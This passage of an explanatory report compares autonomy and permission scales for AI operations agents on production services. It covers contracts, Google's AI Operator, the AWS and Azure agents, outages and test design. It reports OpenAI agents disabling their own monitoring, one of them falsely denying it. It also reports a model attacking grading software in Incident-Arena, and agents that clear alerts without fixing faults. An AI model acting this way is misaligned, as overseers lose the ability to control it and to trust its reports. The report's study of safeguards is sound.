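| Write tools | One request that restarts Catalogue's pods, with no other changes |
| Required evidence | P99 latency above 200 milliseconds for five minutes; memory above 90% of its limit; normal response times from catalogue-db; a saved copy of the pods' logs |
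| Gates | At least two pods are ready; no release is in progress; no restart in the past six hours; the on-call engineer approves |
| Rollout | One pod at a time, with the next only after the new pod is ready |
| Rollback | Stop if a new pod isn't ready within two minutes, and hand over to the engineer |
| Budgets | 20 queries, ten minutes and one restart |
| Audit | A record of every query, the approval, and P99 latency for 30 minutes afterwards |

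The six-hour gate addresses a weakness of maintenance Level 5, where a restart scores the same as a real repair. Under this contract, an agent could restart the service once to relieve the memory leak. When the memory filled again, the gate would block another restart and the engineer would receive the evidence. Saving the logs also helps, since a restart may destroy the best clues to the cause.

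The rollback line is a poor fit because nobody can undo a restart. The contract can only limit the damage by making the agent stop early. That is acceptable for Catalogue, which keeps its data in a separate database, but it would be a weak safeguard for a service that held customers' orders in memory.

Kubernetes' ordinary permissions are too coarse to enforce the second line. A rolling restart edits Catalogue's deployment, so an account that can restart the service this way can also change its image or memory limit. The shop would need a small program that accepts only the restart request and makes the edit itself. Bilal and colleagues likewise recommend narrow interfaces over general command-line access.

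If the shop removed the engineer's approval and let the agent respond to alerts by itself, the agent would move from authority Level 3 to Level 4, but its ability would not change because it would have the same model and tools. The remaining gates would have to catch every bad restart, but they can check only for problems their designers thought of, and they would allow a restart in the busiest minute of a sale.

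Budgets can also limit the probability that a change breaks a rule. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to estimate this probability from tests with an independent check, because the language model can't supply it. Without such tests, there would be little basis for judging whether a change meets a limit of 1%.

The contracts are a proposal, and no system has yet met a complete contract in a published test. Of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues reviewed, one was a copilot, seven were analysts and five were planner–executors. Four of the planner–executors carried out changes, but none completed the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. The share of systems that can make changes is higher than in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, partly because Bilal and colleagues included network operations. The counts also depend on judgement,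 and Bilal and colleagues did not have a second person classify each system independently.

### Separate levels for ability and permission

Ten applicants for a job might all be able to sign a contract for the company, but only the one it appoints is allowed to. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to agents at the oil company ExxonMobil by giving each system two levels.

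| Number | Capability level (C) | Permission level (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when a person calls it | Performs a small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons and helps people decide | Advises, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools for a defined task | Acts under supervision, with approval, reversibility or another safeguard |
| 4 | Plans a whole workflow from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
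| 5 | Monitors, adapts and runs an operation | Makes decisions within a policy, without routine supervision |

The capability level sets a ceiling, so a C3 system can get at most A3. Reviewers then consider whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If not, they go down a level and ask again. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan the whole job, which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on the same source. Another system, rated C3, answers engineers' questions about oil wells, using some 20,000 field reports a year. The company only lets it advise, at A2, because a wrong choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well, and there is often no independent way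 to check the system's answer.

The two cases show only that reviewers can apply the framework. Zheng and colleagues present them as proof that it manages risk effectively, but the paper doesn't report how often either system was wrong or what harm the limits prevented.

The capability levels also describe the kind of work a system does, not how reliably it does it. The agents in the 2024 Sock Shop tests planned, used tools and pursued goals, so a reviewer might well place them at C4. The ceiling would then let an agent that repaired one problem in six operate unsupervised at A4. Only the risk review could prevent this, and the reviewers would need the test results to judge the risk correctly.

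### Scales that start with the human

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the user's role. At Level 1, the engineer is an operator, who runs the investigation and asks the agent for help. At Level 2, the engineer and the agent collaborate and can take over each other's work. At Level 3, the agent leads and consults the engineer, perhaps about whether customers depend on a feature of the new release. At Level 4, the engineer only approves important actions and clears obstacles. At Level 5, the engineer can watch the logs and press an emergency off switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

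Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision. The same model with the same tools could work at any of the five levels, depending on when its developers make it stop and ask. But their definition of a user includes other agents. In the Sock Shop tests, the Catalogue agent's user was sometimes the manager agent, so an "approver" isn't necessarily a person.

Their proposed test makes the level depend partly on capability again. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more active help, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. An agent designed to wait for approval would fail the first round, and so would an agent that often chose the wrong action. Both might pass the second round, the first because the user approved its actions and the other because the user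 rejected its bad ones. Both would then be at user-role Level 4, although only the second is unreliable.

TM Forum, an association of telecom network operators and their suppliers, defines six autonomous network levels, from 0 for manual operation to 5 for full autonomy. Like Google's table, the scale divides functions such as execution, analysis and decision-making between people and systems. An operator can rate one task, such as repairing faults in its mobile network, separately from the rest. This suits large networks, where a single rating for the whole company would hide most of the differences between tasks.

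Goujon (2026), an engineer at IBM France, reorganizes the maintenance scale around the human's role in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*. Goujon calls the proposed architecture AAM/5C.

| AAM Level | What the human does | Repair time |
|---|---|---|
| 0, passive | Follows written instructions by hand | 2 to 4 hours |
| 1, assisted | Starts scripts and interprets the results | 30 to 60 minutes |
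| 2, supervised | Decides whether to carry out recommended actions | 10 to 30 minutes |
| 3, conditional | Supervises and handles cases outside the agent's limits | 1 to 5 minutes |
| 4, governed autonomous | Sets policies and audits decisions | Under 1 minute |

The new scale supplies two things that the maintenance scale lacks. Its equivalent of a car's operating conditions is the range of situations that a policy covers, and its equivalent of pulling over is a return to the last stable state. The third level also differs, because an agent at maintenance Level 3 detects incidents, while one at AAM Level 3 carries out low- and moderate-risk changes without continuous supervision. Goujon notes that the two levels only partly overlap.

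Goujon describes the last repair time as a design target and the others as illustrative, and the book reports no measurements. The design target is far from current results. The agents that Fu and colleagues tested typically needed 3.3 minutes just to make their first correct change. Including times in the scale is a mistake anyway, because speed doesn't measure how much authority a system has. Kubernetes can replace a dead container in seconds under a fixed rule, while a highly autonomous agent may need an hour to repair an unfamiliar database fault.

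### The same agent on every scale

Suppose an agent notices that Catalogue is slow, traces the problem to the new release, prepares a rollback and runs it after the on-call engineer approves. The agent's level depends on which scale is used.

| Scale | What a level grades | Who or what sets the level | Where this agent falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tasks completed | Test results | Up to maintenance Level 5 |
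| Papapanagiotou and colleagues (Google) | Functions performed by automation | Google's review of the agent and its safeguards | Google Level 2 (of 0 to 4) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Strongest action without a new human decision | Behavior in the evaluation | Authority Level 3 (of 0 to 4) |
| Bilal and colleagues | Tools, evidence, gates and budgets | A written contract | Third of four rungs |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ability and permission, separately | Technical assessment, then risk review | C4 and A3 (of 1 to 5) |
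| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The developer's design | User-role Level 4 (of 1 to 5) |
| TM Forum | Functions performed by people and systems | Assessment of each task | Depends on how the operator rates the approval |
| Goujon | The human's role and the risk of the action | The policies in force | AAM Level 2 (of 0 to 4) |

A salesperson could truthfully call this agent Level 2, 3, 4 or 5, depending on the scale. The maintenance scale gives the highest level because it does not account for the approval.

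### The case for each kind of level

Capability levels have the advantage that anyone with the same test can check them. A buyer can run two agents on the same faults and compare the results, as SREGym did. Authority levels don't allow this comparison, because a company can give any agent full control by handing over a password.

Capability also matters when permissions fail, as they did when Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading software in Incident-Arena. The model's formal authority poorly predicted its behavior. A company that sets limits for an agent therefore needs to know what the agent could do if those limits failed.

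Authority levels are closer to the driving standard, which also grades roles rather than success rates. They show the engineer on call what matters most to them, whether it's safe to go to sleep. They also make it easier to assign responsibility. If a rollback at Google Level 2 breaks the shop, investigators can start with the person who approved it. At Google Level 3, they have to start with whoever decided that the agent could act alone and designed the checks.

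However, Feng and colleagues warn that users may approve actions without looking at them. If an engineer approves every rollback at three in the morning without checking it, an agent that needs approval is hardly safer than one that doesn't, and its lower level gives a false impression of human control.

On balance, the level should describe an agent's authority, because permission comes in distinct steps. A rollback, for example, either needs someone's approval or doesn't. An agent's success rate can be anywhere between 0% and 100% and differs from fault to fault, so turning it into a level requires a pass mark, which Zhang and colleagues never set. Test results should be reported next to the level as plain numbers. A useful label might read "authority Level 4 for restarting Catalogue, authority Level 2 for everything else; 57 of 60 test restarts succeeded, and two made the service worse."

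## What happens when agents are allowed to act on production systems?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built agents that can change live services. Google has published the most useful figures, but they measure how much AI helps human engineers. Outsiders still know very little about how often an agent's own repairs succeed in production.

Google's account comes from the paper in which Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out the Google Levels. The paper is undated, but it is probably the Google white paper that two of Papapanagiotou's colleagues, Malesevic and Heiser, announced under a slightly different title in a blog post of 28 May 2026.

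### One incident at Google

Google designed the agent AI Operator to respond first when an alert fires. Suppose it looked after Catalogue, which ran in several groups of machines called cells, and the release with the memory leak had reached one cell.

Latency rises in that cell and an alert fires. Before the alert reaches a person, a separate system named AI Alert takes about two minutes to add context, such as recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents. AI Alert can only read data, and it links its findings to their sources.

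AI Operator then runs several investigations at once. One might process Catalogue's logs while another inspects the services that Catalogue depends on. The agent uses examples of how Google's engineers handled similar incidents to guide its search. The on-call engineer can follow its reasoning on a screen and redirect it at any step. The agent concludes that the release is at fault and proposes to drain the cell, which means taking it off the load balancer so that customers' requests go to the other cells.

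AI Operator can't run that command itself, so it sends a request to Actus, a separate control service that turns the request into an exact plan. Actus then does a dry run, in which the tool reports what would change without changing anything. It also confirms that the request concerns an open incident and looks for other changes in progress that might conflict. For a drain, ordinary software also checks that the remaining cells have enough spare capacity, whether the request came from an agent or a person.

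AI Operator may request Google Level 3, which would let it act without approval. If Actus finds a high risk score or unusual production conditions, it lowers the request to Google Level 2, holds the action and asks an engineer to approve it. The risk assessment covers the time of day, other incidents, releases in progress and the error budget, which is the amount of failure that the SLO still allows. If Catalogue is drained from one cell at four in the morning, the other cells can probably absorb its traffic, but the same drain might overload them during the evening peak. The level can therefore change within a day even when the agent, the fault and the repair are the same.

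After the drain, Actus checks that the change took effect, and AI Operator waits a set time to see whether the alert clears. The agent stops if the alert clears and otherwise investigates again and looks for another repair. A cleared alert is fairly weak evidence that the fault is fixed, as the ITBench script that kept restarting pods showed. Draining the cell would clear Catalogue's alert but leave the leak in the code, and the next cell to receive the release would slow down too.

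If AI Operator can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it immediately hands over to an engineer and posts its whole investigation in Google's incident tool. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every action in progress, block new ones or withdraw Google Level 3 permission from all agents.

Rolling back the release would remove the cause, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect rollbacks to become riskier. Companies that use AI to write code hope to produce up to four times as many changes. If dozens of other changes have gone in since the last good version, returning to it also removes bug fixes and security patches. Google's engineers therefore want to turn off the faulty code through a setting, or have AI write a patch. Changing a setting is quick and easy to reverse, but it is only possible if the programmers included one for that code. A patch is a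 new release written in a hurry, so it could introduce another fault.

### What Google has measured

Google's paper gives five figures, which differ a lot in how much they prove.

| Figure | What it covers | How Google obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time to mitigate | Engineers who receive an AI hypothesis about the cause | A/B test |
| About 44% less time to mitigate | Engineers who use AI-built investigation dashboards, on supported incidents | Not explained |
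| 195% more findings | Anomaly detection within those dashboards | Not explained |
| Hundreds of hours less customer impact | Detectr, which finds outages by analyzing users' complaints | Not explained |
| Thousands of incidents | AI Operator | Count of runs |

The 10% average reduction in incident length is the strongest evidence. The A/B test compared incidents handled with and without Google's software, which shows the engineer one likely cause and some steps for checking it. Differences in incident difficulty or staff experience are unlikely to explain the result, since a proper A/B test balances them between the two groups. But Google doesn't publish the number of incidents or the margin of error. It also reports only speed, whereas Zhao and colleagues reserve their top evidence grade, E4, for comparisons that also measure harm. Wrong hypotheses could have prolonged some outages even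 though the average fell.

The 44% figure is harder to interpret. The dashboards gather the evidence about an incident on one screen, using more than a hundred automated troubleshooters that Google's product teams have built. Teams probably build these for failures they already understand, so the supported incidents may have been the easiest to shorten. The rise in findings doesn't establish whether the dashboards helped, because false leads would also increase the count.

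Both time savings come from helping a person, who still decides on the repair. AI Operator goes further by acting alone on minor incidents, though it needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. Google doesn't disclose how many of the thousands of incidents AI Operator handled alone, how many it repaired or how often it made things worse.

Google could probably calculate these numbers. It stores a record of every run, and a language model compares the agent's actions with what experts did or would have done. Ordinary software grades the final repair strictly, giving no credit for "roll back" unless the agent names the exact program and version. The paper gives one successful run and one failed run as examples. After the failure, the grading model filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

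A published success rate could still overstate how much AI Operator helps. Google wants agents to take over routine incidents first, including task failures known to be transient. Some of these would end without any action, so an agent could appear to fix them by waiting. Google could measure AI Operator's effect by withholding it from a random share of minor incidents, much as it did to test the hypotheses.

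Google has also published demonstrations, which help explain the tools but don't measure results. Despite its title, for example, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) follows an engineer and an AI assistant through a simulated incident, from the first alert to the final report.

### What the AWS and Azure agents may do

Companies that don't run their own AI Operator can buy something similar from their cloud provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells DevOps Agent, which looks for the cause of an incident and then, according to AWS, writes a plan to fix the problem, confirm the fix and reverse the change if necessary. AWS tells customers to give the agent only the read permissions it needs to investigate.

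Until August 2026, people had to carry out the plan. On 25 August, AWS gave the agent the ability to make changes, and Takayama tested it within days (*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, 2026). The ability is off by default. To enable it, a customer has to register a role, a set of permissions that the agent can use, and then switch on agent actions. An operator still has to approve every change. The agent pauses until it receives "approved" or "rejected", according to *ApprovalAction*, an AWS reference page for programmers.

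The role can be very broad. AWS's ready-made policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits everything except most operations of nine services that manage accounts, identities and access. AWS treats these permissions as an upper limit. When an operator approves a change, the agent receives temporary credentials for only that operation on that resource, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains. Even with approval, the agent won't delete resources, alter the boundaries that limit permissions, or pass a role to another service, since passing a role might indirectly give the agent more power.

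Takayama staged two faults. In the first, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent produced a repair plan but couldn't carry it out, because the plan needed an operation that wasn't on AWS's list. In the second, a network route was missing. Takayama pressed the approval button, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. Two staged faults can't establish a success rate, but the first shows that a short list of permitted actions can force an agent to leave an ordinary problem to a person even when it has a repair plan.

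Microsoft gives customers of its Azure SRE Agent more freedom. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent proposes a change and waits for an answer, and an Autonomous mode, in which it makes the change immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production, and a demonstration site's own *Run Modes* page lists it as the default. In the demonstration, a wrong setting has broken a shop's checkout. In Review mode, the agent finds the setting and offers to correct it. In Autonomous mode, it corrects the setting and reports that the checkout works again.

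Microsoft separates the agent's mode, which controls only whether it asks before acting, from its permissions, which control what it can reach. The agent needs both to act. If a customer chooses Autonomous mode but gives the agent only read access, the agent still has to ask an Administrator before it can repair anything. Microsoft explains that if the Administrator agrees, the agent uses that person's credentials for that one operation and then returns to its own identity. Only Administrators can approve changes in Review mode, too, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*.

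With enough permissions, the Azure agent can run any command that Azure's command-line tool accepts. Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode and move to Autonomous when they are confident in the pattern, but this advice doesn't include a measurable threshold for confidence.

At the end of August 2026, the AWS agent could reach Google Level 2 at most, because a person had to approve every change. The Azure agent can reach Level 3 if the customer chooses. The AWS design protects customers who grant too many permissions by mistake, while the safety of the Azure agent depends more on how carefully each customer sets them. This documentation is not evidence of how often either agent repairs a customer's service.

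### When access led to harm

The best-known cases of harm involve general AI tools rather than agents built to maintain services. These cases are relevant because the tools or their users had access to systems that other people depended on.

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, was disrupted. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused the disruption by pushing code to production. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week.

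Amazon blames user error. It says the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access.

Amazon correctly argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same disruption with that role, but this doesn't show that the agent played no part. A role that lets an engineer change production also lets an agent using it do so, and the engineer may not have thought about that when starting the agent. In its statement, Amazon doesn't say whether anyone approved the change that broke the service. Its remedy suggests that the company, too, saw a need for a second person between the tool and production.

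The second case, which newspapers reported in March 2026, is a series of outages in Amazon's online shop within one week. One outage lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards.

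Amazon disputes much of the coverage. It says only one of the outages reviewed at the meeting involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company corrected the problem and updated its guidance. It denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the meeting as mandatory, while Amazon calls such reviews routine.

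In its statement, Amazon describes the cause of the AI-related outage as "unrelated to AI", but also says that the engineer was following an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon doesn't identify the outage, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the tool contributed to the six-hour failure or to a minor one. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, notes that this was Amazon's second public correction of the newspaper in three weeks, and thinks the company had moved from informing to "coping".

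If Amazon's account is right, the tool didn't need access to cause harm. It acted only as a copilot, advising an engineer who had access. Google's hypotheses are the same kind of advice. A link to the source, like those AI Alert provides, might have helped, since the engineer could have noticed how old the wiki page was.

In the third case, two agents at OpenAI weakened the company's monitoring of its own models in October 2026. Both were doing internal coding work and evidently had permission to change the monitoring along with the code. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that each agent considered whether to preserve the safeguard, then treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. One turned off alerts to the security team, and the other removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, then falsely told the user that it had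 not.

The incidents affected nobody outside the company, according to IANS's *OpenAI flags AI misalignment as agents turned off safety alerts* (2026). The damage was a loss of oversight, which may matter more than a short outage because the next mistake can go unnoticed. OpenAI promised more reviews and stricter safety requirements, and is trying to make monitoring harder for a model to disable. It says the behavior could be harmless over-persistence in finishing the task, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet.

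The false denial is one more reason not to rely on an agent's own report. Better wording might have prevented a particular misreading, but nobody can anticipate every misreading. It is safer to put the monitoring where the agent isn't permitted to change it. AWS applies this principle by forbidding its agent to alter permission boundaries, and Google does so by running the safety checks in a separate service.

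### Do engineers lose the skill to take over?

When an agent does most repairs, engineers get less practice for the ones it leaves to them. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem in industrial plants, where operators' manual skills fade when a machine does the routine work. But operators still have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill. Bainbridge suggested regular practice on the real plant or a simulator.

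Papapanagiotou and colleagues, by contrast, consider it counterproductive to artificially preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the growth of the systems. In their view, engineers should move from repairing services to designing the safeguards, which means setting limits for agents, checking the data that Google uses to grade them and governing what they do.

Google makes a strong argument that if AI quadruples the number of code changes, a company can't quadruple the number of people who respond to failures. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also warn that reviewers who face too many changes tire and approve them without really looking, so keeping people busy with routine checks doesn't necessarily keep them skilled.

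But Google's design still relies on the old skills. AI Operator hands an incident to an engineer when it can't find the cause, and Actus asks for approval when production looks unusual. If the agent resolved nine out of ten incidents, an engineer who used to handle 50 a year would handle five, mostly hard ones. The extreme case is the Red Button, which Google intends for catastrophic, complex outages. Engineers would then have to work without the agents on the incidents they had practiced least.

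The attached investigation gives the engineer a starting point, but it can also mislead, because AI Operator hands over only when its investigation has failed or the problem is outside its limits. Clark and colleagues found that agents often pursue the first plausible anomaly, and a tired engineer who reads several pages about the wrong service may well do the same.

The new work still requires the old skills. Experts must verify Google's highest-grade test data, and somebody who has never repaired a failing service will struggle to judge whether an agent chose the right repair. Papapanagiotou's colleagues Malesevic and Heiser want business continuity plans to cover AI failures and require every agent to have an automated or manual backup, though a manual backup won't help much if nobody has used it for two years.

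Neither side of the argument measures how quickly on-call engineers lose their skills, or how much practice would preserve them. Bainbridge's mechanism is plausible enough to plan for, and checking for it would take little effort. A company could turn off the agent for an afternoon every few months, inject a fault into a copy of Catalogue, and time how long the on-call engineer takes to restore it.

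## How can a level be assigned to a particular agent and service?

A company can assign a level in six steps. It specifies the operating conditions, ranks the agent's possible actions by how easily someone could reverse them, sets a pass mark, tests the agent, chooses a fallback, and reviews the result whenever the model or the system changes. Suppose the sock shop does this for an agent that maintains its Catalogue service. The shop's figures are illustrative, and another company would have to choose its own.

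### Naming the operating conditions

The shop writes down where and when the level applies, as a car maker does for a driving feature:

- **Service:** Catalogue only, running in three cells. The agent can read the database's metrics but can't change the database.
- **Failure types:** memory leaks, bad releases, rising traffic and a single slow cell.
- **Load:** normal traffic, with at most one other incident in progress.
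- **Time of day:** off-peak hours and the evening peak, with a separate level for each. Sales are excluded.

The limit on other incidents is based on SRE-Marathon by Tian and colleagues, in which one agent repaired half the faults in a run of five and almost none in a run of sixty. Ordinary software should check these conditions before each action, because an agent that has misread the situation may also misjudge whether it is allowed to act.

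### Ranking the actions

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored five common repairs for reversibility, using 30 past recoveries that people had labeled.

| Action | Score (0 to 1) | Example on Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back a configuration | 0.90 | Restore yesterday's memory limit |
| Limit the request rate | 0.45 | Refuse some of the front end's repeated requests |
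| Shift traffic | 0.30 | Send half of one cell's requests elsewhere |
| Drain | 0.20 | Take a cell off the load balancer |
| Restart | 0.10 | Replace the running pods |

The shop shouldn't simply copy these scores. A restart does Catalogue little harm, because its data is in a separate database. An engineer can also usually return a drained cell to service within minutes.

Cai and colleagues combine the score with an estimate of the damage an action might do to other services, which they get by simulating the action first:

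rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ B_max) × (1 − r)

where r is the reversibility score, B is the estimated damage and B_max is the largest estimate among the actions under consideration. By default, the system carries out an action if the result is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. A restart with half the maximum damage gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so it needs approval.

Under this formula, a configuration rollback always gets at least 0.90, so the system would run it however much damage the simulation predicted. A restart also looks safer whenever another option is very damaging. The shop could fix both problems with an absolute limit on predicted damage.

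In tests with injected faults, a language model acting directly restored the service in 64% of trials and degraded 25.6% of previously healthy services. The full system restored the service in 87.4% of trials and degraded 5.2% of previously healthy services, but sent 35% of actions to a person. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to under 2%, but it also lowered recovery from 94% to 65% and raised the share of actions sent to people from 5% to 80%. The shop has to decide how much recovery it will give up to reduce harm.

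It may also make sense to let an agent diagnose problems well before letting it repair them. In *ARGUS* (2026), a study of a Kubernetes assistant at an industrial partner, engineers relied on the diagnoses but routinely questioned the proposed fixes. The study recommends authorizing command proposals separately from diagnosis.

### Setting the pass mark from an error budget

The team should set the passing score before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever score the agent gets. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) criticizes open-source tools such as K8sGPT and HolmesGPT for not publishing decision rules fixed in advance or a comparison with the language model switched off. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the language model helped or the incident was easy to resolve without it.

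An error budget gives the shop a basis for the mark. Engineers at Google treat 100% as the wrong reliability target for almost any service, because each improvement costs more and users notice it less, as a Google speaker explains in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. They decide instead how much failure is acceptable. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, defines the budget as 1 minus the service-level objective. A service with a 99.9% objective can therefore fail 1,000 requests in a million. Expressed as complete outage over 30 days, that is

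0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes

Suppose Catalogue has six incidents a month, and each one that the agent fails to repair costs 30 minutes. With the 64.3% repair rate that Fu and colleagues report for the best configuration in Incident-Arena, the expected loss is

6 × (1 − 0.643) × 30 ≈ 64 minutes

The shop would exceed its budget by about half. Under Thurgood's policy, it would have to stop all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent problems until the service was back within its objective. The policy also requires a written review of any incident that uses more than 20% (about eight minutes) of a four-week budget, so every failed repair would require one.

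If an engineer takes over early enough to limit each unrepaired incident to 15 minutes, the expected loss falls to 32 minutes, which is within the budget. But that is an average, and three failed repairs in a month would add up to 45 minutes. If the incidents are independent, the probability of at least three failures in a month is about 37%.

The same calculation would give human responders a much lower expected loss, 12 minutes, because database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the failures in DBA-Bench. However, it leaves out the time lost before a successful repair, and people are slower to start. Suppose a successful repair takes the agent five minutes and an engineer 15, including five to wake up and reach a keyboard.

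| Who responds | Repaired | Minutes lost if the repair works | Minutes lost if it fails | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, with a slow handover | 64.3% | 5 | 30 | 84 minutes |
| Agent, with the engineer paged at the same time | 64.3% | 5 | 15 | 51 minutes |
| Engineer alone | 93.4% | 15 | 30 | 96 minutes |

All three exceed the budget, but the agent and engineer together would stay just within it if there were five incidents a month instead of six. However, every incident would wake the engineer. The two repair rates come from different tests, so we can't conclude from the table that agents outperform people, but it does show that speed can matter as much as the success rate.

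The shop could avoid some of the paging by letting the agent work alone for a few minutes first, but a short limit would interrupt repairs that were about to work. In SREGym, the average repair time ranged from about six to 22 minutes, depending on the agent and noise, with each timed-out run counted as 30 minutes (Clark and colleagues).

If the agent repaired 90% of the incidents and the engineer was paged at the same time, the expected loss would be 36 minutes. That leaves about seven minutes for everything else that can go wrong, so the shop sets 90% as its first pass mark.

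The calculation also leaves out any damage from failed repairs, so the shop needs a second threshold, for harm. It requires 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the agent's actions make matters worse. It counts as harm any new fault and any change to a service that the incident didn't affect. Tian and colleagues use a similar measure of risk, which also counts forbidden actions that the safety software blocked.

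### How many tests a claim needs

If the true rate of harmful actions is f, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The shop needs enough trials to make that chance smaller than 5%:

- **To support a rate below 5%:** 59 trials without harm, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049.
- **To support a rate below 1%:** 299 trials without harm, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

Allowing one harmful action raises the first requirement to 93 trials, and allowing two raises it to 124. The shop has to decide in advance how many to allow. If it restarts the count after every bad result, an agent that does harm 5% of the time will eventually pass, with about an even chance of passing within 14 batches of 59.

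The trials must also be independent, which repeated runs of one task are not. An agent that can fix a wrong port number may do so 59 times in a row and still fail on its first DNS fault.

Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a set of repeated ones is worth with

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Cai and colleagues ran 500 trials, but only on five faults with 100 runs each. If the correlation were 0.5, those 500 trials would be worth about ten.

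The shop therefore needs 59 different memory leaks, varied by where the leak is, how fast memory fills, and how busy the shop is. Waiting for real ones isn't practical, because at six incidents a month the shop would need almost ten months to collect 59 incidents of any kind and more than four years to collect 299. Fault injection can supply the variety. SREGym's software can combine its faults and services in 3,623 ways, and SRE-Marathon has a catalog of 700 faults. Variations on one kind of leak are still related, though, so 59 is a minimum.

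### Testing in order of risk

Zhao and colleagues order the tests so that customers are at risk only in the last one. The shop first tests the agent on recordings of past incidents, then has it repair injected faults in a copy of Catalogue. Next, the agent runs in shadow mode, where it investigates live alerts but can't change anything. Finally, the shop lets it take one small, reversible action on part of the live service, such as restarting a single pod.

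Each stage can reveal something the earlier ones could not. For example, testing on the copy shows whether restarts work, and shadow mode shows how often the agent would have restarted a healthy service. Zhao and colleagues add that a company should never claim more than its most realistic test supports, so 59 good restarts on the copy don't prove the agent is safe on the live shop.

They also recommend reporting how many incidents the agent could have attempted as well as how many it did attempt. If it attempts 50 of 80 faults and repairs 48, its success rate is 96% of the faults it attempted but 60% of all faults, and the error budget depends on the second figure.

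### What corresponds to pulling over?

A stopped agent can't do any more damage, but the outage continues, so stopping alone isn't equivalent to a car pulling over. The shop therefore needs one rule for when the agent must stop and another for limiting the outage afterwards.

Bilal and colleagues suggest stopping when the agent has used up its budget, lacks required evidence, fails a safety check, keeps finding contradictory evidence, or would have to exceed its permissions. They warn that their procedure might never end if an agent kept proposing the same plan without using any of its budget. A separate timer that the agent can't change would prevent this.

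The shop has four main ways to limit the outage, and each can make it worse.

**Freezing changes** prevents people from introducing a second fault while the first is unresolved. It is most useful after a series of bad releases, since Thurgood's policy attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. But Google Cloud (2018) describes a release freeze as a last resort. A freeze would not stop a leak that is already filling Catalogue's memory, and if it allowed no exceptions, it would also block the fix.

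Rolling back removes a bad release, but it can make matters worse if the release also changed the database format, because the old version may be unable to read new records or may damage them. A rollback can also remove a security fix.

**Shifting traffic** works when one cell is faulty and the others have spare capacity. If Catalogue's three cells are each at 30% of capacity, draining one raises the other two to 45%. During the evening peak, when each cell is at 70%, draining one would push the other two to 105% and could bring down the whole service. Shifting traffic also doesn't help if the faulty release is already running in all three cells.

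**Calling a human** is technically the safest choice because it changes nothing in the system, but customers wait until that person acts. To hand over an incident, the agent has to page someone rather than file a ticket. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* distinguishes a page, which requires someone to act now, from a ticket, which can wait a few days.

Handing too many decisions to people is also a mistake. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026), two methods that handed over 43.8% and 49.5% of decisions did worse on safety than one that considered the context of each decision.

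For Catalogue, the shop might page the engineer first and freeze other changes. If only one cell is affected and the other two are below 50% of capacity, ordinary software drains the affected cell while the engineer is getting up. The engineer then decides whether to roll back. The agent gives the engineer its evidence and a list of the changes it has made and any checks that failed, so the engineer doesn't have to reconstruct them.

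### Reviewing the level after a change

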